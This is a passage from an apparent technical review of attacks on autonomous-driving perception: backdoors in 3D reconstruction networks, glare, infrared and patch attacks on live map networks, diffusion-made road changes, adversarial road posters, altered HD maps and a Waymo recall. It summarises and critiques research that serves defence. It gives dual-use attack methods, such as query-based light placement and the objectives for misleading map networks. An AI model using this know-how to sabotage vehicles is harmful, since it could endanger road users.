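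Backdoors can target other parts of 3D processing too. *6DAttack* (2025) describes a backdoor that shifts a network's estimate of an object's position and orientation by an offset the attacker chooses. In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that compress and rebuild point clouds of small objects. A trigger in the input made the network output a different shape, such as a computer monitor. With simple poisoning, traces of the real object often remained in the output because the network still encoded its shape. The researchers then added a training term that made the internal codes of poisoned inputs depend less on the original object. This brought the output closer to the false shape in all nine main tests, but it requires the attacker to control the training. The tests were digital and used isolated objects, so they provide little evidence about attacks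 on LiDAR scans of streets.

### Why restoring agreement doesn't remove the object

One might try to clean a suspicious reconstruction by forcing its views to agree. Gao and colleagues prove that this can't remove a false object that already agrees. Let M be the set of all collections of pictures that a single 3D scene can produce from fixed viewpoints. The defence takes a collection Y and replaces it with the closest member of M:

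D(Y) = the Z in M that minimises ‖Z − Y‖.

A one-pass network outputs a single 3D scene, so the pictures rendered from it are always consistent with one another. A defence that replaces a set of pictures with the closest set that a single 3D scene could produce will therefore return them unchanged, whether or not that scene matches the real one.

Taking the median brightness across five views discards a false value that appears in only one view, but keeps one that appears in all five. In the researchers' test, such a median removed an object that appeared in one view but left the backdoor's success rate at 98 per cent.

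The proof covers only defences that check whether the network's output pictures agree with each other. Other information can still expose the object. Gao and colleagues list patterns in the input, knowledge of what a scene should contain, and trusted clean references.

The faint pattern barely changes the input photographs, so they still show the real street, while the reconstruction contains an object that isn't there. Comparing renderings with the photographs could reveal a ruined scene, and it might reveal this object too. Briefly fitting the reconstruction to the photographs might even remove the object. *GhostSplat* includes neither among its defences, so their success rates are unknown. Both would fail against an attacker who paints the object into the photographs.

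### Seven defences

Gao and colleagues tried seven defences on one poisoned pixelSplat network with an initial success rate of about 98 per cent.

| Defence | Attack success afterwards (%) | Loss of quality on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Median over five views | 98 | Not reported |
| STRIP | Not reported | Not reported |
| Neural Cleanse | Not reported | Not reported |
| Filter for the pattern's frequencies | 0, or 90 with a shifted pattern | 5.9 dB |
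| Fine-pruning | About 90 | 11 dB |
| Gentle fine-tuning on clean data | 60–80 | None found |
| Stronger fine-tuning on clean data | 0 | None found |

STRIP blends the input with other images and looks for outputs that stay unusually similar. It failed here because blending weakened the pattern that activates the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that would activate a backdoor, but it found the wrong one. Both methods come from image classification, where a backdoor changes a label rather than a whole scene.

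The filter made every clean reconstruction worse, and it stopped working when the attacker moved the pattern to other frequencies. Fine-pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that seem inactive on clean data, badly damaged the reconstructions and left the backdoor in place.

Fine-tuning continues the network's training on clean examples. A gentle version left most of the backdoor intact, while one that made changes three times as large at each step removed it. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one network and one backdoor.

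### How far to trust fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed backdoors less consistently in other studies. In *BadDepth*, five rounds of fine-tuning didn't weaken the backdoor in any of the four depth networks. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that fine-tuning removed a similar backdoor from all 11 image classifiers in one test setup but from only 1 of 8 in another.

Stronger fine-tuning can also seriously damage a model. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested it on world models, networks that predict how a situation will develop and that a controller can use to learn how to act. After gentle fine-tuning of a poisoned model, the controller scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. The strongest setting closed this gap, with scores of 648 without the trigger and 670 with it. But at that setting, a model that had never been poisoned scored only 156, compared with 957 after gentle fine-tuning.

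*TARE* recommends this kind of comparison with an unpoisoned model. If poisoning has lowered a network's quality, fine-tuning may restore some of it and hide the damage the defence causes. This could apply to *GhostSplat*, where the poisoned pixelSplat had slightly lower quality than the original before fine-tuning. The paper reports no loss of quality from the stronger fine-tuning, but it doesn't give the result of the same fine-tuning on the original network.

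A company could instead train a new network to imitate the suspicious one on clean images, which is called distillation. If the trigger never appears in those images, the new network may not learn the hidden rule. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026). Distillation cut the success rate of artificial triggers from at least 96 per cent to less than 1 per cent. When the trigger was a pattern that already occurs in ordinary images, 95 to 99 per cent of attacks still worked. The trigger in *GhostSplat* is artificial, so distillation might remove that backdoor. An attacker who expected this defence could look for a trigger that is common in street images, although nobody has shown that this works for 3D reconstruction.

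Even a success rate of zero doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that apparently cleaned models can keep traces of the backdoor, and that an attacker can reactivate it by only querying the model. *GhostSplat* reports no attempt to reactivate the backdoor after the stronger fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also can't clean weights that it doesn't change, so a product built on a frozen network would keep any backdoor in that network.

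## Attacks on road boundaries, lanes and obstacles in live maps

In online map construction, a network predicts the lines that a planner needs, such as road edges and lane dividers, directly from the current camera images, without building a detailed 3D scene. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, published what they believe is the first attack on such networks. Their attack and the later ones in this section change what the cameras see, usually with light or a printed pattern, and don't tamper with the network's weights. Most of the evidence comes from recorded nuScenes drives with simulated interference, and a few tests used a real vehicle.

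### From six images to ordered points

The cars in these tests have six cameras that together cover every direction. An encoder turns each image into a grid of feature vectors, as in a one-pass reconstruction network. The network uses the cameras' positions to compute which pixels could show a given patch of ground, then collects the features in a single overhead grid, called a bird's-eye view. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a version of MapTR, a popular network of this kind, whose grid covers 60 metres along the road and 30 metres across it. The grid has 200 × 100 cells, each 30 centimetres square.

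A decoder then turns the overhead grid into lines. It has a fixed number of slots, 50 in this version, and each can hold one map element. Over several rounds, the decoder updates each slot with information from the grid and the other slots. For each slot, it outputs a type (road edge, lane divider or pedestrian crossing), a confidence score and a list of points, typically 20. The points, joined in order, form the edge, the divider or the outline of the crossing.

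The exchange between slots lets the predicted shape of one road edge influence the opposite one. This helps when a parked lorry hides part of an edge, but it also lets an attacker who hides part of an edge make the network fill the gap with the wrong shape.

### Average precision for a map

To score a predicted line, testers measure its Chamfer distance (the average nearest-point distance) from the real line. A prediction counts as correct if this distance is below a threshold. Hu and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

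Testers rank the predictions by confidence and go down the list. At each correct one, they record the precision, which is the share of predictions so far that are correct. Suppose a street has two real edges and the network predicts three lines, of which the first and third are correct. The precision is 1 at the first correct line and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision (AP) is about 83 per cent. They average this over the distance thresholds, and then over the three types of element to get the mean average precision (mAP).

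AP can miss errors that matter to a driver. If 17 of an edge's 20 points are right and the last three are 3 metres off, the average distance is about 0.45 metres, so the edge passes even the strictest threshold. Those three points could mark the entrance to a side street. The studies therefore also run a planner on the predicted map.

### A mirrored edge at forks and merges

Lou and colleagues noticed that MapTR and another network, VectorMapNet, often drew a straight road where the real road forked. They call a scene symmetrical if the road's left and right edges have similar or mirrored shapes, as on a straight road or at a regular crossroads. In an asymmetrical scene, such as a fork or a merge, one edge turns away while the other stays fairly straight.

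They found such scenes by comparing the curvature of the two edges and using a vision-language model (GPT-4o) to remove false matches. They then ran both networks on 100 scenes of each kind without interference and classified the predicted maps by the same method.

| Network | Real layout | Predicted symmetrical | Predicted asymmetrical | No edge predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | Symmetrical | 80 | 19 | 1 |
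| MapTR | Asymmetrical | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| VectorMapNet | Symmetrical | 89 | 7 | 4 |
| VectorMapNet | Asymmetrical | 60 | 32 | 8 |

MapTR misclassified 35 asymmetrical scenes according to the paper's text, but 31 according to its table. If the other entries in that row are right, the correct figure must be 31, because the row adds up to 100 only with that number.

The bias is clear for VectorMapNet, which made 60 errors towards symmetry and 7 away from it. MapTR made 31 and 19, a gap that could just about arise by chance with 100 scenes of each kind. A separate test gives stronger evidence of the bias in MapTR. A simulated roadside patch meant to make asymmetrical scenes look symmetrical cut AP for road edges from 48.9 to 39.2 per cent, while the reverse attack on symmetrical scenes cut it only from 60.4 to 59.1.

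### Glare and patches beside the road

Let I be the camera images, T(I, θ) the images with an attack θ in place, and M the map network. The attacker looks for

the θ that minimises L(M(T(I, θ)), V*),

where V* is the false edge the attacker wants and L measures how far the predicted edge is from it. In a road-straightening attack, V* is a copy of the straight edge on the other side, shifted by the width of the road, so the turn disappears. An early-turn attack has no fixed V*. It uses a loss that rewards any outward shift of the turning edge, so that the predicted road extends past the real kerb and the car may turn too soon.

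Lou and colleagues tried two ways of producing these errors. One is glare from a roadside light, which hides the part of the scene where the edge starts to turn. The attacker only needs to submit simulated images to the network and look at the maps it returns to choose the light's position. The other is a printed patch, whose pattern can't be designed without the network's weights.

They tested both on 100 asymmetrical nuScenes scenes, with up to 400 queries per attack. The planner, a standard search algorithm called Hybrid A*, used only MapTR's live map. A scene counts as having an unreachable goal if the planner can't find a path to at least one of its goals, and as having an unsafe plan if any planned path crosses a real road edge.

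| Simulated attack | AP for road edges (%) | Unreachable goal (% of scenes) | Unsafe plan (% of scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 27 | 10 |
| Straightening, glare | 39.9 | 44 | – |
| Straightening, patch | 39.0 | 44 | – |
| Early turn, glare | 46.2 | – | 27 |
| Early turn, patch | 44.2 | – | 21 |

The paper's headline fall in average precision of "up to 9.9%" is a drop of 9.9 percentage points, from 48.9 to 39.0, and applies only to road edges. For all three types of element together, the largest fall was 6.9 points. The 44 per cent of scenes with an unreachable goal includes the 27 per cent where the planner failed without any attack.

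The abstract says that unsafe plans rose "by up to 27%", but the results show a rise from 10 to 27 per cent, or 17 percentage points. The introduction correctly says "to 27%". In the appendix, the early-turn attacks on the same network reach only 26 per cent with glare and 17 per cent with a patch, perhaps because those figures come from a separate run.

Much of the effect of glare doesn't depend on knowing about the symmetry bias. Glare at the best of many random roadside positions, chosen with the same number of queries as the targeted search, raised the share of unsafe plans from 10 to 22 per cent. The targeted search added five more points. For straightening, random positions accounted for 7 of the 17 points.

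Three other networks were also vulnerable. For GeMap, which is more accurate than MapTR, straightening raised the share of scenes with an unreachable goal from 19 to as much as 39 per cent. For a version of GeMap that also uses LiDAR, the share rose from 15 to 27 per cent, although the attack left the LiDAR data untouched. This network evidently still relied partly on the cameras, even though LiDAR measures the shape of the ground accurately.

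The largest change was in VAD, an end-to-end driving network that also outputs a map. Its mAP fell from 50.8 to as low as 19.4 per cent. The average error of its planned path rose from 0.77 metres to nearly the same value under all four attacks (3.69 to 3.71 metres), though two hide a turn and two move it. A general failure on disturbed images may therefore explain this result better than symmetry bias.

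### Eight scenes on real roads

The researchers also drove a test car with six cameras on closed roads in an industrial park. The figures here use the eight real scenes covered in the experiments section, which gives a count for each attack, although the introduction mentions successful attacks in five.

Without interference, MapTR drew the turn correctly in seven scenes and straightened it in one. It drew a straight road in all eight scenes with glare and in seven with a patch. The early-turn attack succeeded in only three scenes with glare and two with a patch. In one of the three glare scenes, the edge had disappeared, which the researchers counted as a success.

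They repeated the attacks in two cloudy scenes and two at night. Straightening the road worked in both cloudy scenes, with either glare or a patch. At night, only straightening with glare worked, because the cameras could hardly see the patch. In a test with traffic, a passing vehicle that briefly hid the turn was enough to make the map show a straight road, so the same error can occur without an attacker.

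These tests measured the map at one chosen moment in each scene. The researchers ran MapTR on images the car had recorded there, so the tests don't show how a car would have driven. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect weakens once the car passes the light or patch. Software that combines maps from several moments might recover the turn, but by then the car could be too close to take it.

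### Why the bias arises, and retraining against it

Lou and colleagues trace the bias partly to the training data, in which only 2,471 of 10,305 usable scenes (24 per cent) were asymmetrical. They also measured how much MapTR's predictions varied when they switched off random parts of the network. The variation was 0.178 when MapTR wrongly predicted a symmetrical road and 0.464 when it predicted an asymmetrical one. They conclude that the network is overconfident in its symmetrical errors, though straight lines may vary less anyway. The exchange between slots also contributes. So does the free list of points, because no rule prevents a curve from becoming a straight line.

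As a defence, they trained MapTR for ten more rounds on the 2,471 asymmetrical scenes.

| Measure | Original MapTR | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AP for road edges, no attack (%) | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Unreachable goal, glare (%) | 44 | 33 |
| Unreachable goal, patch (%) | 44 | 41 |
| Unsafe plan, glare (%) | 26 | 21 |
| Unsafe plan, patch (%) | 17 | 18 |

The paper's summary of these results doesn't match its tables. The summary reports a 5.2-point improvement in road-edge AP, but the tables show 3.8 points. It also reports a 3-point reduction in unsafe plans, but the tables show a 5-point reduction for glare and a 1-point increase for the patch.

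Judging by the tables, retraining helps against glare but does little against patches. The retrained network started from a higher score, but the straightening patch still lowered its AP for road edges by 10.9 points, from 52.7 to 41.8, about as much as before retraining. The paper doesn't give the share of unreachable goals for the retrained network without an attack, so some of the improvement under glare may come from better maps in general. It's also unclear whether the extra training made the network worse at mapping ordinary symmetrical roads.

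### When another edge preserves the turn

Some single-light attacks failed because other road edges were still visible to the car's cameras. A side street has two curved edges, and glare may hide only one. Hu and colleagues found that the network could then use the other to reconstruct the turn. They call this the cross-boundary compensation effect.

TwinIR (August 2026) uses light to disturb up to two places, keeping the second light only if it brings the predicted map closer to the attacker's goal. To make the road appear straight, the attack obscures both curved edges of the side street and leaves the straight edge across the road visible, because that edge supports the false shape. To make a turn appear early, it obscures the turning edge and the straight edge opposite, and leaves the edge beyond the turn visible. The attacker needs recordings of the place and the ability to query the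 network, but not access to its weights.

The researchers used the same 100 asymmetrical scenes and the same type of planner as Lou and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of scenes under each of three conditions: no attack, one light and TwinIR.

| Network | Unreachable goal | Unsafe plan |
|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26 → 40 → 51 | 13 → 26 → 32 |
| MapTR | 27 → 44 → 55 | 10 → 27 → 30 |
| DAMap | 26 → 41 → 53 | 14 → 25 → 33 |

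The straightening results are consistent across all three networks. Using five lights instead of two lowered mAP by only another 0.6 to 0.7 points, which fits the idea that most of the useful evidence is at two edges.

However, the comparison favors TwinIR. According to the main text, both attacks had the same query budget, but according to the appendix, TwinIR takes the best position from the one-light search, which tries up to 400 candidates, and then tries 400 more for the second light. The paper also has no test with a second light in a random place, so the effect of hiding the compensating edge can't be separated from the effect of more glare.

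Two visible lights would be conspicuous, so TwinIR uses near-infrared light, which people barely notice but many camera sensors can detect. In a test on a closed field, the researchers recorded images from a stationary vehicle and later ran the map network on them. They show one example of each attack working but report no success counts. The vehicle's cameras had no infrared filter, which would presumably have blocked much of the glare. The digital tests don't account for such filters either, because they paint the glare directly into the images.

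### Shadows and wet roads

Defenders can often weaken an attacker's computed pixel changes by compressing or smoothing the images. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (May 2026), Wang, Song and colleagues looked for changes that would survive these defenses because they resemble ordinary shadows, wet patches or road texture.

Their program, MIRAGE, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images by gradually removing noise. This one learned from recorded drives. MIRAGE converts the six camera images into the model's internal codes z, makes a limited change δ to the codes, adds some noise and lets the model turn the result back into images. The model also receives the true road layout, which is meant to keep the lanes and edges where they are. If D stands for this whole conversion back to images, the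 attacker looks for

the δ that minimises J(M(D(z + δ))), provided that no code changes by more than ε,

where J is low when the map contains the attacker's error. An optional term favours changes that match a description such as "a road with shadows". The search requires the weights of the map network.

Wang and colleagues tested MIRAGE on MapTR with two aims, using 100 randomly chosen nuScenes scenes for each. When they tried to remove road edges, the number MapTR detected fell by 58 per cent, from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. An ordinary pixel attack removed 72 per cent, and roadside patches like those of Lou and colleagues removed 19 per cent. The patches may have done poorly partly because most of these scenes were presumably symmetrical.

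In tests of adding false edges, MIRAGE raised the average number of detected edges from about 9.0 to 10.9, while the other two attacks added none. These counts don't show how many false edges appeared where the attacker wanted them. The planner stopped short or swerved in 33 per cent of scenes under MIRAGE and in 25 per cent under the pixel attack, even though the pixel attack reduced the number of edges.

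The study reports that MIRAGE corrupted 96 per cent of planned paths, but this figure includes every scene in which the cost of the path rose at all. By the same measure, the patches that were meant to add edges and had almost no effect on the map still corrupted 87 per cent of paths. The share of paths that crossed an edge in the clean map is more informative, and was 52 per cent when MIRAGE removed edges and 15 per cent when it added them.

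MIRAGE's changes survived simple defences better than pixel noise did. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, restored 81 per cent of the edges removed by the pixel attack but only 36 per cent of those removed by MIRAGE. A stronger defence, which passes the images through another diffusion model, removed about three-quarters of MIRAGE's false edges but restored only a third of the missing ones.

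It is less certain that MIRAGE's changes could occur on a real street. Two vision-language models classified 80 and 84 per cent of the altured images as realistic, compared with 97 and 99 per cent of the originals, but no people judged the images. MIRAGE also doesn't require a shadow to line up between adjacent cameras' images, as a real shadow would, so some of the changes may be impossible to reproduce.

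The researchers tried to roughly reproduce this on a private road by drawing the main patterns in chalk. A lane divider disappeared from MapTR's map in one test, and a false pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a false edge appeared in another. They call this a proof of concept. They didn't test arbitrary chalk marks for comparison, and they made the recordings at different times of day, so the design of the pattern may not have caused the errors.

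### Ghost vehicles on the road surface

The attacks described so far change the fixed parts of a map. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, instead attacked detectors that locate vehicles in 3D from camera images. Their method, AdvRoad, computes a car-sized poster that looks like road surface but makes the detector report a vehicle where the poster lies. It trains an image generator to imitate road photographs while fooling the detector, then searches for the generated poster that works best in a particular scene. The method requires the detector's weights.

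In digital tests on nuScenes, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The success rate was 37 to 63 per cent across six detectors, compared with less than 2 per cent without a poster and 6 to 45 per cent with a picture of a real car. Retraining detectors on examples of the posters cut the success rate to about 20 per cent.

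In physical tests with a printed poster, the rate was 49 per cent in sunlight, 28 per cent in shade and 20 per cent indoors. The researchers trained the detector themselves for their own camera, so these rates may not apply to a commercial detector.

The digital tests counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, but a planner may use a higher threshold. The posters were also only 7 to 10 metres from the car. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 3 metres between those distances in 0.22 seconds, enough time for about two images at ten per second. Wang and colleagues expect driving software to dismiss as noise any object that appears in only one or two images. At 10 km/h, the car takes about a second, so the attack seems more plausible in slow traffic.

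AdvRoad tested attacks on object detection, so it doesn't show that a false obstacle would appear in every kind of live map. Many vehicles also use 3D occupancy prediction, which divides the space around the car into small blocks and predicts which ones are occupied. This lets a planner avoid objects that the detector has no class for, such as a fallen load. Direct evidence about attacks on occupancy prediction is thin, and none of the studies in this section tested them.

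Camera-based occupancy networks may be somewhat vulnerable, because they also have to infer depth from images and many build a feature grid much like that of the detectors that AdvRoad fooled. However, a flat poster would have to make the network mark blocks above the road as occupied, which is a different error from drawing a box around a car that isn't there. False depths from stereo or LiDAR attacks might fill those blocks more directly, but that is also an inference.

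### What each attacker has to know

| Attack | Access to the network | Access to the place | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, Lou and colleagues | Queries | A map or recordings, and a roadside position | 100 recorded scenes, 8 real ones |
| Patch, Lou and colleagues | Weights | The same | The same |
| TwinIR, Hu and colleagues | Queries | Recordings, and one or two roadside positions | 100 recorded scenes, physical examples without counts |
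| MIRAGE, Wang and colleagues | Weights | Recordings, and a way to alter the road's appearance | 100 recorded scenes per aim, one chalk demonstration |
| AdvRoad, Wang and colleagues | Weights | The road surface itself | 2,000 digital placements, one printed poster in five conditions |

A commercial car's network is usually secret, so an attacker who can't query it has to rely on attacks designed on another network. Lou and colleagues tested whether such attacks transfer by designing them on MapTR and using them against VectorMapNet. The straightening attack raised the share of scenes with an unreachable goal from 58 to 66 per cent with glare and to 73 per cent with a patch. The early-turn attack, which could send a car over a kerb, did not transfer, and the share of unsafe plans stayed at 24 to 25 per cent. These results come from only one pair of networks.

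MIRAGE's images, designed using MapTR, moved VAD's planned path by an average of 0.54 metres. The pixel attack and the patches moved it by 0.46 metres, so most of this effect wasn't specific to natural-looking changes.

### Live map, stored map or both

Lou, Hu and the MIRAGE team measured unreachable goals and unsafe plans using planners that had only the live map, so their results show what happens when the planner has nothing to check a false edge against. Many vehicles also carry a stored HD map, and the harm then depends on how the planner combines the two. The table shows the likely outcome of each rule for combining them, if the stored map is correct and the car's position estimate is accurate. These outcomes follow from how each rule works, and none of these studies tested them.

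| What the planner trusts | The live map hides a turn | The live map moves an edge outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Live map only | It can't plan the turn | It may plan a path over the kerb |
| Stored map only | No effect | No effect |
| Both, treating an edge in either map as real | It can't plan the turn | The stored edge keeps the path on the road |
| Both, preferring the stored map in a conflict | No effect | No effect |

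Treating every edge as real would prevent the more dangerous of the two errors, but it lets an attacker block a road by adding one false edge, as MIRAGE tried to do. Preferring the stored map avoids both problems but ignores roadworks and other real changes, which are a main reason for building a live map. A planner could instead slow down when the maps differ and wait for a closer view. An attacker could then still cause delays, but would find it harder to cause a collision.

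A stored map offers this protection only if it is independent of the live one. If cars upload their live maps to update the stored map, a false edge could eventually appear in both. The car also needs an accurate position to use the stored map. The LiDAR attacks described earlier moved position estimates by several metres, which would shift every stored edge relative to the car.

Lou and colleagues argue that commercial systems are exposed too, because their planners rarely check map inputs rigorously. They did not test a commercial system, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because the software is closed. A car may also have LiDAR or a separate obstacle detector that would sense a kerb before the wheels reached it. In these studies, a planner proposed each unsafe path from one false map, but a real car would usually revise its path several times before driving it.

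## What a false map does to vehicles and map providers

A stored map can protect a car from a false live map only if the stored map is right. If it is wrong, the car may not detect the error in time, because an HD map also describes places beyond the reach of the car's sensors. Wijaya and colleagues put the map's range at more than 200 metres, including road around corners. At 50 km/h, a car takes over 14 seconds to cover that distance, and its software may plan with the error for most of that time before its sensors can detect it.

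The evidence on false maps comes from recorded and simulated drives, tests of commercial cars, one recall, and an experiment with phones on a real street. None of it starts from a poisoned NeRF or 3DGS scene, but it shows what a wrong map entry can do, regardless of its cause.

### How a map error spreads through the software

Driving software uses the map at four stages. Localisation compares stored features with what the sensors detect to find the car's position. Prediction uses the lanes to estimate where other road users will go. Route choice selects the streets, and planning selects the exact path and speed. The effects in the table are inferences from these uses.

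| False entry | Localisation | Prediction | Route choice | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing road edge | Fewer features to match | Other cars may seem free to leave the road | Little effect | The path may cross a kerb or pass too close to a pole |
| Displaced lane | The position may shift with the lane | Other cars seem likely to follow the false lane | Little effect, unless the lane seems blocked | The car drives off-centre |
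| False or missing sign | A wrong landmark | Other cars seem likely to stop, or not to | A false no-entry sign closes a street | A needless stop, or reliance on the camera alone |
| False obstacle | A wrong landmark | Other cars seem likely to swerve | The street may seem blocked | Braking or a detour |

A displaced lane does the most harm when the landmarks around it are correct. Suppose the map places a landmark *a* metres too far to the right. A car that measures its distance from this landmark will place itself *a* metres too far to the right as well. If the map also places the centre of the lane *b* metres too far to the right, a car that tries to drive in the centre will end up

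b − a

metres to the right of the real centre. If the whole street is in the wrong place, *a* equals *b* and the errors cancel, at least for a car that doesn't rely on satellite positions. If only the lane has moved, by 1.5 metres, the car drives 1.5 metres off-centre. A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it would be 0.7 metres over the line.

Moving only the landmark would push the car the other way, but software normally matches many landmarks. One false landmark among 20 equally weighted ones would shift the car by only 7.5 centimetres. An attacker who can move only one map entry therefore gains more by moving the lane.

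### False maps and predicted paths

Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, measured how altered maps affect the prediction stage. They scored a predicted path by its average displacement error,

ADE = (1/N) Σ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖,

where pₜ is the predicted position at moment t, qₜ is the actual one, and N is the number of moments. The attack changes the map around a road user to make this error, plus the error at the last moment, as large as possible.

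Two of the four predictors tested read the map as an image, so the attack slightly changed pixel values or flipped a small number of pixels. The other two read lanes as lists of points, and the attack moved each coordinate by up to 1.0 (presumably metres). On recorded nuScenes drives, prediction errors rose by 29 to 110 per cent.

The attacker must be able to change the map on the server from which the car downloads it, and also needs either the predictor's parameters or the ability to query the predictor. The attack's formula also uses the road user's recent path and actual future path, and someone who edits a stored map in advance knows neither. A fixed change that has to mislead predictors about every passing car would probably be weaker. The tests were digital and measured predicted paths, so they don't show how a car would have responded.

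Zheng and colleagues report that two defences worked against the attack. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) also finds that training predictors on altered maps makes them more robust.

Predictors can also go wrong when the map is right but the road has an unfamiliar shape. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues tested this in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021). They bent the roads in recorded scenes into new turns and ripples, moved the vehicles' past paths to match, and slowed the vehicles where a bend was too sharp for their speed. The paths predicted by three predictors left the road in 1 to 2 per cent of cases in the original scenes and 63 to 82 per cent in the altered ones. A simple rule-based program that followed the centre of the lane stayed on the road in almost all the altered scenes.

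This result doesn't carry over directly to false maps, because Bahari and colleagues changed the road itself, so a predictor that ignored a bend made a mistake. If the bend existed only in the map, ignoring it would be correct, and the lane-following program would be wrong. The software that follows the map most faithfully, which is the safest when the map is correct, is therefore also the most exposed to a false map.

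Maps also protect predictors from other attacks, so removing the map from prediction wouldn't solve the problem. *DTP-Attack* (2026) misled predictors by slightly altering the past paths of other vehicles, and succeeded less often against a version of the predictor Trajectron++ that used a map than against the standard version. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023) tested predictors with missing road information, late detections and noise, and found that errors rose by up to 1,445 per cent. That is the worst result across all three problems, so it can't be attributed to missing road information alone.

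Lou and colleagues tested a printed patch in a real scene and found that it made a merging lane disappear from the live map, which could leave a car unprepared for fast traffic joining from the side.

### When the rest of the system overrules an error

A wrong prediction doesn't always change how a car drives. The review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how errors in perception and localisation can pass into planning, but adds that attacks on planning depend heavily on the particular map, rules and planner. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), attacking the sensors without altering the map produced false LiDAR detections, which led to wrong predictions and then to collisions in up to 63 per cent of cases on a public dataset.

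*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving programs, NEAT, TCP and Rails, with their code unchanged. All three came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. The attackers knew the weights of the network that processes camera images but could not alter satellite positions or any other part of the program. They placed printed-style patches at two locations in one simulated town, a straight road and a right turn.

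Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, but patches designed to steer it failed at first. The steering patches did change the direction that the networks in TCP and NEAT output. However, both programs compare this direction with the direction to the next GPS target point on the route, and if the two differ too much, the programs steer towards the target point instead.

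When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rule, probably because its controller, which converts a planned path into steering commands, smoothed out the error. But when the researchers forced a constant wrong direction with the rules off, a car could leave its lane, so the controller doesn't block a strong, lasting error. They calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of the town's locations.

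In these tests the camera images were false and the route was correct. If a false map moved the target points instead, the same rule might override the network when it was correct and steer the car the wrong way. Wong and colleagues didn't test that case, and two locations in one simulator are a small sample. Their results still suggest that a false obstacle or stop sign in a map would affect driving more reliably than a displaced lane, because the programs had a rule for correcting the steering but evidently none for preventing a needless stop.

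### Signs in the car's memory and in the map

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested commercial cars instead of research networks in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to hide the signs from four car models by best-selling US brands. They designed the stickers using public neural networks. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, design network and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function on a particular car, so the low average doesn't mean every car is safe.

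One likely reason is a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has passed the sign, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than 3 seconds.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, which has probability pⁿ, but to show a false one it must succeed at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 chances, hiding a sign with *p* = 0.9 succeeds in only 12 per cent of approaches, while faking one with *p* = 0.1 succeeds in 88 per cent. Successive images resemble each other, so the chances aren't independent and the true gap is probably smaller. When Wang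 and colleagues took the memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less.

The system remembers a sign that the car has just seen and clears it after the car has passed, whereas an HD map stores signs for every car and every drive. If the software treats a sign as real when either the camera or the map contains it, deleting a sign from the map achieves little as long as the camera can see the real one. A false sign in the map is harder to disprove, because the camera may see no sign when a lorry is blocking its view. False speed limits need a different rule, since the camera and the map may give different limits. Obeying the lower limit avoids speeding but lets an attacker slow down motorway traffic.

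How long a false sign stays in a map may depend on the map's format. The layered scheme described earlier puts signs in its permanent static layer, while NDS, another map standard, treats road signs and speed limits as volatile data, according to Wijaya and colleagues.

### A missing road edge in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed. The car had some damage, but nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 672 vehicles and lists both the driving software and the map as recalled components.

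The report states that a collision could occur if four conditions were all true:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm that hitting it would cause.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
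- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The missing edge was therefore only part of the failure. The report leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank and describes no tampering. A company spokesperson told The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". By contrast, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, about an earlier collision with a pickup truck being towed backwards, concerns a wrong prediction of another vehicle's motion and lists software as the component.

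An attacker who deleted a road edge would create only one of the four conditions. The car could still avoid the pole if its perception system rated the pole as dangerous. Waymo fixed both weaknesses by updating its software to respond better to poles and adding the hard road edges beside them to its map. According to the report, these edges help the map meet Waymo's own specifications, which implies that the earlier map did not meet them everywhere.

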